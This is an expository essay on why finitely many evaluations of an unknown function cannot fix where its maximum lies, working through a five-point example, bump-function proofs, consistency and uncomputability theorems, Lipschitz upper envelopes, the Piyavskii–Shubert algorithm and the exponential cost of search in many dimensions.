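# Underdetermination in black-box optimisation: why a finite sample of function evaluations leaves the location of the optimum open

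## What a finite sample of an unknown function tells us

Black-box optimisation is the search for the input at which an unknown function takes its highest value, when the searcher can study the function only by choosing inputs and observing outputs. Such a black-box function may be a physical process that nobody can write down as a formula, or a simulation too complex to analyse. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (Larson, Menickelly and Wild, 2019) lists other names for the field, including gradient-free and zeroth-order optimisation. Every search stops after finitely many observations, which do not by themselves fix the function's values anywhere else, so they leave open where the highest value lies. Philosophers of science, following Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, call this underdetermination. Black-box optimisation is an unusually clear example because one can write down the competing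 answers and calculate with them.

*Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine* (Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for a better recipe for turning human stem cells into retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of dark cells behind the retina. A robot varied seven settings, such as the concentration of an inhibitor and the force of the pipette that loosens the cells from the dish. The settings allowed some 200 million combinations, but each round of culture had room for only 48 dishes and took 40 to 45 days. The team ran three rounds and scored each dish by the share of its area that had turned brown. When they repeated the five best recipes, the average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.81, compared with 0.43 for the starting recipe.

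Kanda and colleagues report a large improvement, but their data cannot establish their claim that the system "autonomously discovered the optimal combination of seven parameters", because the robot tried 143 conditions, fewer than one in a million of those available.

Such samples are small because each observation can take a lot of time or resources. Sugawara, Taguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of time-consuming experimental conditions using pseudo-experimental data*, mention a tissue culture that takes up to five weeks, so fifty experiments in a row could take 250 weeks. In other settings, an observation means drilling a borehole or treating a patient.

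### The vocabulary of the problem

An evaluation is one query of the function, which gives one input and its output. Kanda's evaluations were noisy, and the highest single score in the search, 0.91, was well above any of the averages from repeated evaluations. Noise is a separate difficulty, and the underlying problem is easier to see without it, so we assume evaluations are exact unless we mention noise. The only uncertainty left is about inputs that nobody has tried.

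The maximum is the highest value the function takes anywhere in its domain, the set of allowed inputs. A maximiser is an input at which the function takes that value. If there are several, *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (2026) fixes one of them. Larson and colleagues confine their long survey mostly to methods that find a local optimum, a point better than its neighbours, because finding the maximum over the whole domain is so much harder.

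A search ends with a recommended point, and its simple regret is the function's maximum minus its value at that point. The regret is zero if the recommended point is a maximiser. With exact evaluations, the obvious recommendation is the best input tried so far, but a search can recommend a different one. *BoLT* (2026), a benchmark built from resource-intensive tuning tasks for language models, scores both the best input tried and the input at which a fitted model predicts the highest value, which may not have been evaluated. On one of its problems, the method that led on the first measure did not lead on the second.

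Simple regret is the difference between a function's maximum and the best value a search has found. The maximum is unknown in a real search, so researchers can compute simple regret only on benchmarks where they know the maximum beforehand, as Sugawara and colleagues do.

### Five points and three curves

Suppose the domain is the interval [0,1] and a searcher has made five evaluations.

| Input | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
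|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

When plotted, the five evaluations look like a hill with its top at or near 0.5. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives a function h that agrees with all of them and has its maximum, 0.8, at 0.5. On the left half h(x) = 0.2 + 1.2x, and on the last quarter h(x) = 0.6 − 1.2(x − 0.75).

Now consider the product

p(x) = x(x − 0.25)(x − 0.5)(x − 0.75)(x − 1).

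At each of the five inputs, one of the factors is zero, so the product p(x) is zero. The function h(x) + C·p(x) therefore passes through all five points for any value of C. Between the points, its value can be almost anything, depending on C.

Take C = 1000 and look at x = 0.09. The five factors are 0.09, −0.16, −0.41, −0.66 and −0.91, and since four of them are negative the product is positive:

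0.09 × 0.16 × 0.41 × 0.66 × 0.91 ≈ 0.003546.

Multiplying by 1000 gives 3.546. The straight line adds 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.09 = 0.308, so the maximum of the curve is about 3.85, to two decimals. The curve also has a lower peak of about 2.08 near 0.64, and a searcher who started at 0.5 and walked uphill would stop there.

With C = −1000, the factors at x = 0.91 have the same sizes as before, but only one is negative, so their product is −0.003546 and the added term is again +3.546. The straight line contributes 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.16 = 0.408, so the total is about 3.95.

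| Function | Value at 0.09 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.91 | Maximiser | Simple regret of recommending 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 (straight lines) | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C = 1000 | 3.85 | 0.80 | −3.14 | near 0.09 | 3.05 |
| C = −1000 | −3.24 | 0.80 | 3.95 | near 0.91 | 3.15 |

The consistent set contains every function that the searcher's assumptions allow and that agrees with all evaluations so far. All three functions belong to it. A rival function is a member of this set whose maximiser is not at the proposed point. If the proposal is 0.5, the curves with C = 1000 and C = −1000 are both rivals. A bolder guess does not help, because a searcher who recommends 0.09 when the truth is C = −1000 has a simple regret of about 7.19.

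*Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026), a survey of what one can recover from function values, uses the term "fooling function" for a related device, a function that is zero at every sampled point and rises between them as far as the assumptions permit. Its negative is also zero at those points, so no method that uses only the values there can tell the two apart.

Jeffreys (1948) made this argument in *Theory of Probability*, long before the modern theory, using the example of a falling body. Physicists write its distance below a fixed level at time t as a + ut + ½gt². Adding a term that is zero at every observation time produces a new law that fits the record just as well but can give any distance at the next moment. One more observation rules out infinitely many such laws, but infinitely many others still fit.

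Most people would dismiss the two wild curves on sight, and in most applications they would probably be right. Since all three functions match the five numbers exactly, the grounds for dismissing two of them must be beliefs held before seeing the data. One such belief is a restriction, an assumption that excludes some functions outright, for example every function that climbs too steeply. Another is a prior, a probability distribution over functions, which may make the curve with C = 1000 very improbable without excluding it.

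Hennig and Schuler (2011), in *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization*, hold that reasoning about the optimum on a continuous domain is "impossible without prior assumptions". They imagine someone who defends a proposed optimum by pointing to infinitely many functions that fit the data and have their optimum there. A critic can always reply with infinitely many functions that also fit the data but have their optimum elsewhere. Settling the dispute would require comparing the sizes of these two infinite sets, and in their account a prior assigns those sizes.

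### Which function, how high, and where

Data that do not fix the function may still fix its maximiser. Which function it is, how high its maximum is and where the maximum lies are separate questions, and a searcher can answer one without answering the others.

Suppose a restriction guarantees that the function never decreases on [0,1]. Then the right-hand end is a maximiser, whether the function is x, x² or a staircase, and the searcher knows this before making a single evaluation. One evaluation at 1 gives the height of the maximum. Which function it is will normally stay open however many more evaluations follow. (The exception is a function with equal values at 0 and 1, which must be constant.)

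The five-point example shows the same separation without any such restriction. Near 0.5 the added term changes the slope by C/64, which is at most 0.78 in size if C lies between −50 and 50. The straight lines rise to 0.5 with slope 1.2 and fall away with slope −0.8, so the peak stays where it is, and elsewhere the added term is too small to lift the function to 0.8. Infinitely many different functions therefore share the same maximum and the same maximiser. Functions can also share a maximum value but have different maximisers. For example, C = 1000 and C = −972 both give a maximum of about 3.85, near opposite ends of the interval.

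Kanda's search is a practical example of partial knowledge about the maximum value. The score is a share of an area, so it cannot exceed 1. An average of 0.81 can therefore improve by at most about 0.19, whichever of the 200 million combinations is best.

Traub and Woźniakowski make the general argument in *Perspectives on information-based complexity*. Many functions produce the same data, and the answer to a question about the unknown function may differ among them. How well anyone can answer the question from the data depends on how widely those answers vary. If the answer is the same for every function that fits the data, the data determine it, even though the function itself remains unknown.

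Statisticians also distinguish the size of a maximum from its location when data are noisy. *Optimal two-stage procedures for estimating location and size of the maximum* (2013) treats them as two targets, and gives finding the best spot to drill a well as an example of estimating location. The paper repeats a folklore result that locating a smooth peak is as hard as estimating the function's slope. This is plausible because a smooth function is nearly flat around its peak, so inputs some way from the maximiser give almost the maximum value.

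However, estimating the optimal value is sometimes hardly easier, in the worst case, than approximating the entire function. Krieg and Ullrich report that this happens when the restrictions leave a symmetric and convex set of functions, meaning one that contains the negative of each member and every weighted average of two members. For such a set, the smallest error anyone can guarantee in estimating the optimal value is at least half the smallest error they can guarantee in approximating the entire function. The result does not apply to the non-decreasing functions, because the negative of a rising function falls and so the set is not symmetric.

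### Choosing the points, and running out of them

A searcher can fix all the inputs in advance, as with the five evenly spaced points, or choose them adaptively, basing each one on the outputs so far. Kanda's robot combined the two methods. It had to choose the conditions for 48 dishes at once, but it planned each round using the results of the previous one.

Using earlier outputs to choose each new evaluation point can give a much smaller error than fixing all the points in advance. Krieg and Ullrich consider the task of finding where a continuous function that increases from −1 to 1 on [0,1] crosses zero. The guaranteed error is 1/22 with ten evenly spaced evaluations, but 1/2048 with ten adaptive ones that each halve the interval that must contain the crossing. Traub and Woźniakowski recall a similar result for maxima from Jack Kiefer's 1948 master's thesis, which showed that a sampling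 pattern based on the Fibonacci numbers is optimal for a function with a single peak. These gains depend on knowing that the function is increasing or has one peak, because otherwise the searcher could not use an output to decide which part of the domain to discard.

Evidence underdetermines the answer to a question when it is compatible with more than one answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with a shopping bill. Someone spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. They did not buy six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. We can therefore learn a good deal from evidence that underdetermines the answer. The five evaluations prove that the maximum is at least 0.8 and that none of the inputs 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 is a maximiser, since 0.5 has a higher value than any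 of them, but they do not prove that 0.5 is a maximiser.

Whether further evaluations could settle where the maximum is depends on the domain. If 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 were the only possible inputs, the five evaluations would settle the function, its maximum of 0.8 and its maximiser at 0.5. After only four, the function could still have taken any value at the fifth input. Evaluating every input in a finite domain always settles the question, but without a restriction on the function, nothing less may be enough. In Kanda's case, the obstacle is time and money, since evaluating every input would take over four million rounds of 48 dishes, or roughly 450,000 years for one robot at 40 days a round.

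A sixth evaluation does not settle where the maximum lies on the whole interval [0,1]. Suppose the searcher checks the curve that peaks near 0.09 by evaluating the function there, and observes 0.308, exactly on the straight line. This eliminates both wild curves, since one equals 3.85 at that input and the other −3.24. But multiplying the old product by (x − 0.09) makes it zero at all six inputs, and we can add −1000 times the result to the straight lines. At 0.91 this adds 3.546 × 0.82, or about 2.91, so the new function reaches 3.32 there. It fits all six evaluations, and its maximiser is again near 0.91. After a seventh evaluation, the same construction would need a seventh factor.

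## Proofs that a rival function always fits the data

The polynomial used to build rivals for the five evaluations changes the function almost everywhere between them. Most proofs instead use a bump, which changes the function only in one small region. This construction works for any number of evaluations and dimensions, and it also yields theorems about what search algorithms can achieve.

### Building a bump

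Take any n inputs in [0,1]. They cut the interval into at most n + 1 gaps whose lengths add up to 1, so at least one gap has length 1/(n + 1) or more. Choose a centre c inside a gap, and a radius r so small that no evaluated input lies within r of c. For inputs closer to c than r, define

b(x) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − u²)), where u = (x − c)/r,

and set b(x) = 0 everywhere else. At the centre u is 0 and b equals 1. Towards the edges 1 − u² shrinks to zero, the exponent falls without limit, and b flattens out so quickly that all its derivatives reach zero as well. The bump therefore joins the flat part without a kink, and one can differentiate it as often as one likes.

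Let f be any function that fits the evaluations, with maximum M, and let g(x) = f(x) + H·b(x). For any height H, g agrees with f at every evaluated input. If H is larger than M − f(c), then g(c) is above M, while outside the bump g equals f and never exceeds M. Every maximiser of g therefore lies within r of c.

In the five-point example, let f be the straight-line function h, and take c = 0.6, r = 0.05 and H = 5. None of the five inputs lies between 0.55 and 0.65. Since h(0.6) = 0.72, the new function reaches 5.72 at 0.6, although the highest observed value is still 0.8.

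*Global Continuous Optimization with Error Bound and Fast Convergence* (Kawaguchi, Maruyama and Zheng, 2016) reports L. C. W. Dixon's general conclusion from 1978 that no number of evaluations can guarantee a value close to the maximum, because the maximum may sit on an arbitrarily high and narrow peak. Assuming that the function is smooth does not help, since g has as many derivatives as f. Measuring the slope at each input as well as the value would not help either, because the bump and all its derivatives are zero there.

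Analyticity is a stronger kind of smoothness that excludes bumps. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. Yarotsky (2012), in *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, points out that one can alter such a function locally and keep it infinitely smooth, but not analytic. A finite sample still leaves rivals among the analytic functions, because adding a multiple of the earlier polynomial to an analytic function gives another analytic function. By contrast, the values of an analytic function at infinitely many different inputs in [0,1] determine it completely.

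### Why adaptive and random choices do not help

The argument holds even though the bump is placed after the inputs are known. A good algorithm would not have searched the right gap in response to the bump, because until it evaluates the function inside the bump, every value it observes is the same as it would be without the bump.

Yarotsky's formal definition makes this easy to check. A deterministic algorithm consists of a starting input x₁ and a list of rules. Rule k takes the first k inputs with their outputs and returns the next input. We run the algorithm on f for n evaluations and note the inputs it chooses and the point it finally recommends. We then add a bump to f away from all these points, call the new function g, and run the algorithm on g.

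The algorithm starts at the same input x₁ on g as on f, because it chose x₁ before observing anything. It also observes the same output, since g equals f at x₁. The first rule therefore receives the same pair and returns the same x₂, where g again equals f. By induction, the algorithm makes the same n evaluations on both functions and recommends the same point. By raising H, we can make its simple regret on g as large as we like.

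Every algorithm fails on some function, but that function has to be chosen after the algorithm, because no single function makes all algorithms fail. For example, an algorithm that evaluates c first finds the peak of g immediately, but it fails on some other function.

Choosing inputs at random does not help much either. Suppose an algorithm makes 99 evaluations, drawing each input from a distribution that may depend on everything it has observed, and then recommends a point, which makes 100 points in all. Divide [0,1] into 10,000 cells of equal length. When the algorithm runs on f, the expected numbers of points in the cells add up to 100, so at least one cell has an expected number of 0.01 or less. The probability that any of the 100 points falls in that cell is at most 1%. If we put the bump there, the algorithm misses it with probability at least 99%.

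This last step assumes that the bump does not change the algorithm's chance of entering the cell. In *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization*, Serré, Kalogeratos and Vayatis (2025) justify this assumption by proving that if two functions agree on a set E, any sequence of evaluations that stays inside E is equally probable for both. They illustrate the theorem with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws its inputs from a bell-shaped distribution whose position and shape it keeps adjusting. They ran it on two functions that differed only outside E. The samples had the same distribution for both functions when they were confined to E, and different distributions when they were free to leave.

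Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, state the general result for functions of limited steepness. A function is Lipschitz if, for some number L, called its Lipschitz constant, its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. For any algorithm, any number of evaluations, any loss C and any probability below 1, there is a Lipschitz function on which the best value found is at least C below the maximum, with at least that probability. Malherbe and Vayatis remark that the result "might not be very surprising", because L may be as large as the construction needs.

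A deterministic search that misses a bump will miss it on every run, whereas a search that draws inputs uniformly from the domain has a new chance of hitting it with each draw. If the bump is one ten-thousandth as wide as the domain, the random search needs about 6,900 evaluations for an even chance of hitting it. After that many evaluations, functions with much narrower bumps would still fit the data.

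### Searching for ever

No finite search is guaranteed to find the maximum of every continuous function, but a search that continues forever can be consistent, meaning that the best value it has found converges to the maximum. Aimo Törn and Antanas Žilinskas gave an exact condition for consistency, which Yarotsky states for continuous functions on a compact domain, such as a closed interval or a closed box. A deterministic algorithm is consistent for every continuous function if and only if, for every such function, the inputs it evaluates are dense, meaning that they eventually enter every region of the domain, however small.

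One half of the proof uses only continuity. Let x* be a maximiser of f. For any tolerance ε, all inputs close enough to x* have values within ε of the maximum. A dense sequence eventually reaches one of these inputs, and from then on the best value found is within ε of the maximum.

The other half uses the bump. If the algorithm's inputs are not dense on some continuous function f, there is a small region that they never enter, even if the search goes on for ever. Adding a high enough bump inside that region gives a new function g whose maximum exceeds that of f by 1. The algorithm receives the same outputs on g as on f at every step, so it never samples the region on g either, and its best value stays at least 1 below the maximum of g.

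An algorithm that neglects a region when run on f may still find the maximum of f quickly and be right to ignore the rest of the domain. The proof shows only that the same behaviour is a mistake on the rival function g. Yarotsky uses this step to show that expected improvement, a popular rule for choosing the next input from a probability model, fails on some very smooth functions.

Malherbe and Vayatis proved a version of the criterion that covers random algorithms and Lipschitz functions. Their version replaces density with the condition that the distance from the worst-covered input to its nearest evaluation shrinks to zero in probability. They conclude that any consistent method ends up covering the whole domain, whatever values it observes. Serré and colleagues found that this 2017 proof fails when f is constant. They repaired it and checked the new proof with Lean, a program that verifies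 mathematical arguments. Their bump is a cone of height 2(max f − min f + 1), where the added 1 keeps the height positive even when f is constant. For the straight-line function h, whose values run from 0.2 to 0.8, the cone would be 3.2 high.

C. P. Stephens and W. Baritompa published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1998. It allows the algorithm more information than function values, and it applies to more classes of functions. Lovison, in *Global Search Perspectives for Multiobjective Optimization*, sets out its two main assumptions:

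- The algorithm is deterministic and uses only local information, meaning anything that would be the same for two functions that agree in some neighbourhood of the evaluated inputs. This includes values, derivatives of any order, the steepest slope between two evaluated inputs, and a polynomial fitted through the evaluations.
- The class of functions is "sufficiently rich". Given any function in the class, any input and any small region around it, the class contains another function that takes whatever value we like at that input and equals the first function outside the region.

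Under the theorem, such an algorithm gets arbitrarily close to a maximiser of every function in the class if and only if its inputs are dense for every function in the class. Continuous functions, infinitely smooth functions, Lipschitz functions and continuous functions with a single maximiser each form a sufficiently rich class. Non-decreasing functions do not, because a bump would make the function fall again. Functions that share one fixed Lipschitz constant do not either, because a high enough bump in a small region would be too steep.

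The theorem also implies that an algorithm cannot both come close to every maximum and have its inputs converge only to maximisers. If the inputs are dense, they keep returning to every part of the domain, including the parts where the function is low, even though the best value found converges.

Stephens and Baritompa reached similar conclusions for stochastic methods. Their example is simulated annealing as people use it in practice, a method that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. On some functions, its probability of success is arbitrarily small.

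Consistency is nevertheless easy to obtain. The sequence 0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 3/8 and so on is dense in [0,1], so an algorithm that evaluates the function at each point in turn and ignores every output is consistent for all continuous functions. Yarotsky notes that occasionally inserting a point from such a sequence could make an inconsistent method consistent. If only every thousandth evaluation came from the sequence, the method would be consistent but would behave almost exactly as before over any realistic number of evaluations.

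### Convergence without a stopping rule

Solis and Wets (1981) give the best-known positive result about random search in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*. They state it for minimisation, but we restate it here for maximisation. The algorithm keeps a current point, draws a random sample at each step, and computes a new current point from the two. Solis and Wets assume that the new point is at least as good as both the old point and the sample, provided that the sample lies in the domain. They also assume that, for any part of the domain with positive volume, the probability that no sample ever lands in it is zero.

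Under these assumptions, the probability that the current point is nearly optimal tends to 1. Once a sample lands among the nearly optimal points, the current point stays among them, by the first assumption. The probability that no sample has landed there after k steps is at most the product of the k separate probabilities of missing, which tends to zero by the second assumption.

The function does not have to be continuous, but if it isn't, "nearly optimal" needs a special meaning. For example, a function might equal −x² everywhere except at x = 1, where its value is 10. A random search will almost surely never draw exactly 1, so it will almost surely miss the maximum. Solis and Wets therefore replace the maximum with the highest level that the function approaches on a set of positive volume, which is 0 in this example if the domain includes an interval around 0. For a continuous function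 on an interval or a box, this level is the ordinary maximum.

Like density for deterministic algorithms, the second assumption rules out a search that permanently neglects any region. Solis and Wets observe that methods which sample only near the current point usually violate this assumption, and that for any such method it is not difficult to find a function that traps the search away from the optimum.

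This theorem does not conflict with the bump argument. Solis and Wets fix a function and let the number of evaluations grow, so the search has unlimited time to find whatever bumps that function has. In the bump argument, the number of evaluations is fixed first and the function is chosen afterwards. Some number of evaluations will probably be enough for any given function, but no single number is enough for all functions.

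Solis and Wets calculate how many samples a random search needs before it can stop with a given confidence of having found a nearly optimal point. If each sample has a probability of at least m of landing among the nearly optimal points, the probability that k samples all miss them is at most (1 − m)^k. Bringing this bound below 5% takes 299 samples if m is 0.01, and about three million if m is one in a million. But they point out that one seldom knows a lower bound for m in the problems for which people use random search. One cannot infer such a bound from the samples, because for any finite set of them there are functions that fit the observations and whose nearly optimal points occupy as small a region as we like. Solis and Wets cite Dixon's argument that one can always redefine the function in some unsampled region so that the optimum lies there, and they conclude that "the search for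 a good stopping criterion seems doomed to fail".

Törn, in *Global Optimization*, reaches the same conclusion by considering the region of attraction of the maximum, the set of starting points from which a local search would climb to it. A search can succeed only if it evaluates at least one point in this region. The searcher cannot tell whether it has done so without some information about the region's size, which the observed values do not reveal. Törn infers that the general problem is unsolvable and that users must be prepared to accept non-global solutions.

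*Optimization Techniques in Quantum Information* (2025) summarises Arnold Neumaier's classification of methods, which reflects this difference. Incomplete methods are heuristics that may never reach the optimum. Asymptotically complete methods reach it if they run for ever, but provide no way to tell when they have done so. Complete methods establish that they have reached it, up to a chosen tolerance, and rigorous methods do so even when the computer's arithmetic is inexact. Dense sequences and the random searches of Solis and Wets are asymptotically complete. No method that uses only function evaluations can be complete for all continuous functions.

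Lakshmanan (2024), in *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model*, states this impossibility in terms of computability theory. The function is continuous, need not be convex, and has a closed and bounded domain in d-dimensional space. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, gets information about the function only from an oracle. It submits an input with finitely many digits and a desired precision, and receives a rational number within that precision of the true value. The machine computes the optimum if, for any tolerance ε, it halts and outputs a point whose value is within ε of the optimal value. Lakshmanan proves that no machine can do this for all such functions, and that no machine can compute the optimal value to within ε for all of them either.

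Lakshmanan's proof uses the simpler problem of deciding whether a function is zero everywhere. A machine that has received only zeros cannot rule out a function that is nonzero at some input it has not tried. The bump gives a more direct proof. Suppose a machine halts on f and outputs a point. It has made finitely many queries, so we can add a bump to f that avoids both the queried points and the output. On the new function, the machine receives the same answers, so it halts at the same moment and outputs the same point. By making the bump tall enough, we can put the value at that point as far below the new maximum as we choose.

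The optimum is "uncomputable" in this theorem because a finite set of evaluations does not contain enough information to locate it. Unlimited computing speed or intelligence would not help. Alan Turing's halting problem is different, because there the machine is given a complete program and still cannot determine whether that program will ever stop. Lakshmanan also accepts that an ordinary grid search converges to the optimum, so the theorem does not contradict the results about density, since it excludes only a search that stops and guarantees its answer.

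Additional knowledge about the function can restore computability. Lakshmanan gives a known Lipschitz constant as one example. Another is a known lower bound on the size of the region of attraction, the quantity that Törn says the searcher lacks. The knowledge need not concern steepness or size. For non-decreasing functions on [0,1], one evaluation at the right-hand end is still enough.

### Existence and likelihood

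All these proofs establish that rivals exist, but they don't establish how seriously a searcher should take them. The proposer of an optimum and the critic in Hennig and Schuler's thought experiment disagree about how seriously to take the rivals. The critic can always construct another rival, since adding a suitable bump to any of the proposer's functions gives one that fits the data equally well and peaks elsewhere.

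The critic and the proposer each have as many functions on their side as there are real numbers, so counting functions does not settle the argument. Neither can have more, because that is the total number of continuous functions on [0,1]. Both reach this total because the critic can offer a different function for each sufficiently large height of the bump, and the proposer can offer one for each depth of a dip placed in the same gap.

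Intervals present a similar difficulty, because [0, 0.1] and [0.1, 1] contain equally many points. Length gives us a natural way to compare them, but spaces of functions have no such natural measure, so Hennig and Schuler have to choose a prior before they can compare the two sets. The prior then gives each input a definite probability (or probability density) of being the maximiser, which is the probability of drawing a function that is nowhere higher than at that input. They regard the need to choose a prior as a limitation of inference in general, not just of optimisation.

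Where a searcher expects to find the maximiser can depend on the choice of prior. Suppose the only possible functions are the straight-line function h and the two wild curves with C = 1000 and C = −1000. One searcher gives h a prior probability of 98% and each curve 1%, while another gives each function a third. The five evaluations have the same outputs under all three functions, so by Bayes' rule they leave these probabilities unchanged. The first searcher is still 98% sure that the maximiser is at 0.5, while the second still thinks it is more likely to be somewhere else.

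Many researchers in the field side with the first searcher. Malherbe and Vayatis derive a worst-case bound for functions with a fixed Lipschitz constant, then remark that the functions that give this bound are spikes, almost constant everywhere, and of little practical interest. This judgement is reasonable for the functions people usually want to optimise, but it rests on experience with such functions, not on the evaluations or the theorems.

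A weak assumption can be enough to exclude a rival. The rival with the bump at 0.6 rises from 0.76 to 5.72 over a distance of 0.05, an average slope of about 99, whereas the straight lines between the five evaluations never have a slope above 1.2. A searcher who knew only that the true function's slope never exceeds 50 could reject that rival without further evaluations.

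## Worst-case bounds when the function's steepness is known

A limit on steepness does more than reject single rivals. Suppose the searcher knows a Lipschitz constant L for the unknown function. An evaluation at a then bounds the function everywhere, because f(x) cannot exceed f(a) + L|x − a|. On a graph this bound is a V that stands on the evaluated point (in higher dimensions, a cone). Every evaluation adds a V and the function must stay below them all, so the best upper bound at x is the lowest one there:

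U(x) = the smallest of the numbers f(xᵢ) + L|x − xᵢ|.

We call U the upper envelope.

### The envelope over the five points

Between two neighbouring inputs a and b, the envelope climbs from f(a) with slope L until it meets the line that descends to f(b) with slope −L. The lines meet at the height

(f(a) + f(b))/2 + L(b − a)/2.

With L = 2, the envelope between 0.5 and 0.75 in the running example has a peak value of 0.95, which is the average of the two outputs (0.7) plus the second term (0.25). The peak is at the input 0.575, where both lines give the same value: 0.8 + 2 × 0.075 = 0.95 and 0.6 + 2 × 0.175 = 0.95. The same calculation for every gap gives the following peaks.

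| Gap | Peak of the envelope, L = 2 | Peak of the envelope, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.60 at 0.20 | 0.85 at 0.1625 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.90 at 0.45 | 1.15 at 0.4125 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.95 at 0.575 | 1.20 at 0.60 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.70 at 0.80 | 0.95 at 0.8375 |

With L = 2 the maximum is therefore at most 0.95. No maximiser lies in either outer gap, because the function stays below 0.8 there and equals 0.8 at 0.5. In the two middle gaps, a maximiser must lie where the envelope is at least 0.8. On the left, 0.5 + 2(x − 0.25) reaches 0.8 at x = 0.40, and on the right, 0.6 + 2(0.75 − x) falls to 0.8 at x = 0.65, so every maximiser is in [0.40, 0.65]. A searcher who recommends 0.5 can also state a certificate of 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15, which is an upper bound on the simple regret for every function in the consistent set.

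These bounds are the best possible, because the envelope itself has Lipschitz constant 2 and passes through all five points, so it belongs to the consistent set. Its maximiser is 0.575. The true maximum may still lie somewhere other than 0.5, but it must be nearby, and it can exceed the value at 0.5 by at most 0.15.

With L = 4, all four peaks are above 0.8, so the searcher cannot exclude any of the gaps. The evaluations still rule out parts of each gap, leaving [0.15, 0.175], [0.325, 0.70] and [0.80, 0.875], a little under half of the interval. The certificate grows to 0.40. The smallest Lipschitz constant that fits the data is 1.2, the steepest slope between neighbouring points. Even with that value, the maximum could be as high as 0.85 and the maximiser could lie anywhere in [0.5, 0.583].

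### Evaluating where the bound is highest

In 1972, S. A. Piyavskii and Bruno Shubert each published an algorithm that uses the envelope to choose the next input. It evaluates the function where the envelope is highest, adds the new V, and repeats. It can stop as soon as the top of the envelope is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best value found.

Suppose L = 2 and the true function is h, which joins the five points with straight lines. The algorithm evaluates at 0.575 and observes 0.74, which lowers the envelope's peak between 0.5 and 0.75 from 0.95 to 0.845. The envelope's highest point is now 0.90, at 0.45. Evaluating there also gives 0.74 and lowers the peak between 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.82. After seven evaluations, the maximum is at most 0.845 and the certificate for 0.5 is 0.045.

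*Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) explains why the algorithm makes few evaluations in poor regions. If the value at an evaluated input is Δ below the maximum, every later evaluation is at least Δ/L away from that input. This is because the algorithm always evaluates the input where the envelope is highest, and the envelope there is at least as high as the function's maximum. At the input already evaluated, the envelope equals the observed value, which is Δ lower. Since the envelope's slope never exceeds L, it can rise by Δ only over a distance of at least Δ/L. If h is the true function, the output 0.2 at input 0 means that all later evaluations are at least 0.3 away from 0.

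The argument works under a weaker assumption than the full Lipschitz condition. Bouttier and colleagues assume only that the function falls by at most L times the distance from one of its maximisers. The function may be discontinuous at every other input.

How fast the regret falls depends on the function's shape near its maximum. The shape determines how many points, spaced about r/L apart, fit in the region where the function is within r of its maximum. If the function falls away from its peak like a cone, the region's width shrinks in proportion to the spacing, so the count stays bounded as r shrinks, and the regret falls exponentially with the number of evaluations n. If the peak is rounded and quadratic, the width shrinks only like the square root of r, so the count grows like r^(−d/2) in d dimensions, and the guaranteed regret falls like n^(−2/d). In the slowest case, the guaranteed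 regret falls like n^(−1/d).

Finding the top of the envelope is hard in high dimensions, so the algorithm suits functions that are much slower to evaluate than the envelope. Other methods simplify this step. The LIPO algorithm of Malherbe and Vayatis, for instance, draws its next input at random from those where the envelope is at least as high as the best value found so far. *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to noisy evaluations. Its envelope lies above the function with high probability instead of certainty, and a user who stops the search early still gets a valid bound on the error.

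### The count in many dimensions

In lecture slides on the complexity of optimisation, Nesterov works out how many evaluations guarantee a regret of at most ε for every function with Lipschitz constant L. The domain here is the d-dimensional unit cube, and the distance between two inputs is their largest coordinate difference. His argument uses a "resisting oracle", an imaginary opponent who replies 0 to every query and chooses the function only after the search has stopped.

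The count follows from comparing volumes. The inputs within ε/L of an evaluated input fill at most a cube with side 2ε/L and volume (2ε/L)^d. If n such cubes have a total volume below 1, they cannot cover the domain, so some input z is more than ε/L away from every evaluation. The opponent chooses a cone that peaks at z, falls with slope L, and is zero from there on. It is zero at every evaluated input, as the opponent replied, but its height at z is more than ε. A searcher who recommends one of the evaluated inputs has a regret above ε. To rule this out, the search needs at least

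(L/2ε)^d

evaluations. (Recommending an input that the search has not evaluated can lower this number by one at most.)

A grid achieves this count when L/2ε is a whole number. The grid divides each side of the cube into L/2ε equal parts, and the function is evaluated at the centre of every cell. Every input, including the maximiser, is then within ε/L of an evaluated point, so the best value found is within ε of the maximum. For L = 2 and ε = 0.05, each side has 20 parts.

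| Dimensions | Evaluations needed for L = 2, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 7 | 1.28 billion |
| 10 | about 10^13 |

At one evaluation per second, the search in ten dimensions would take over 300,000 years. Halving the tolerance would multiply the number of evaluations by 1,024. Choosing inputs adaptively does not reduce this number, because the opponent always gives the same answer and the search has nothing to adapt to.

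*A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) derives a count of the same order for more general domains and concludes that, from this perspective, black-box optimisation is "essentially doomed in high dimension". The exponent is the dimension of the set of allowed inputs, so it is 2 if these form a two-dimensional surface inside a ten-dimensional space. *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates* (2026) adds that bounds based on a Gaussian process, a probability model of the function, still depend on dimension unless the searcher also assumes some simpler structure.

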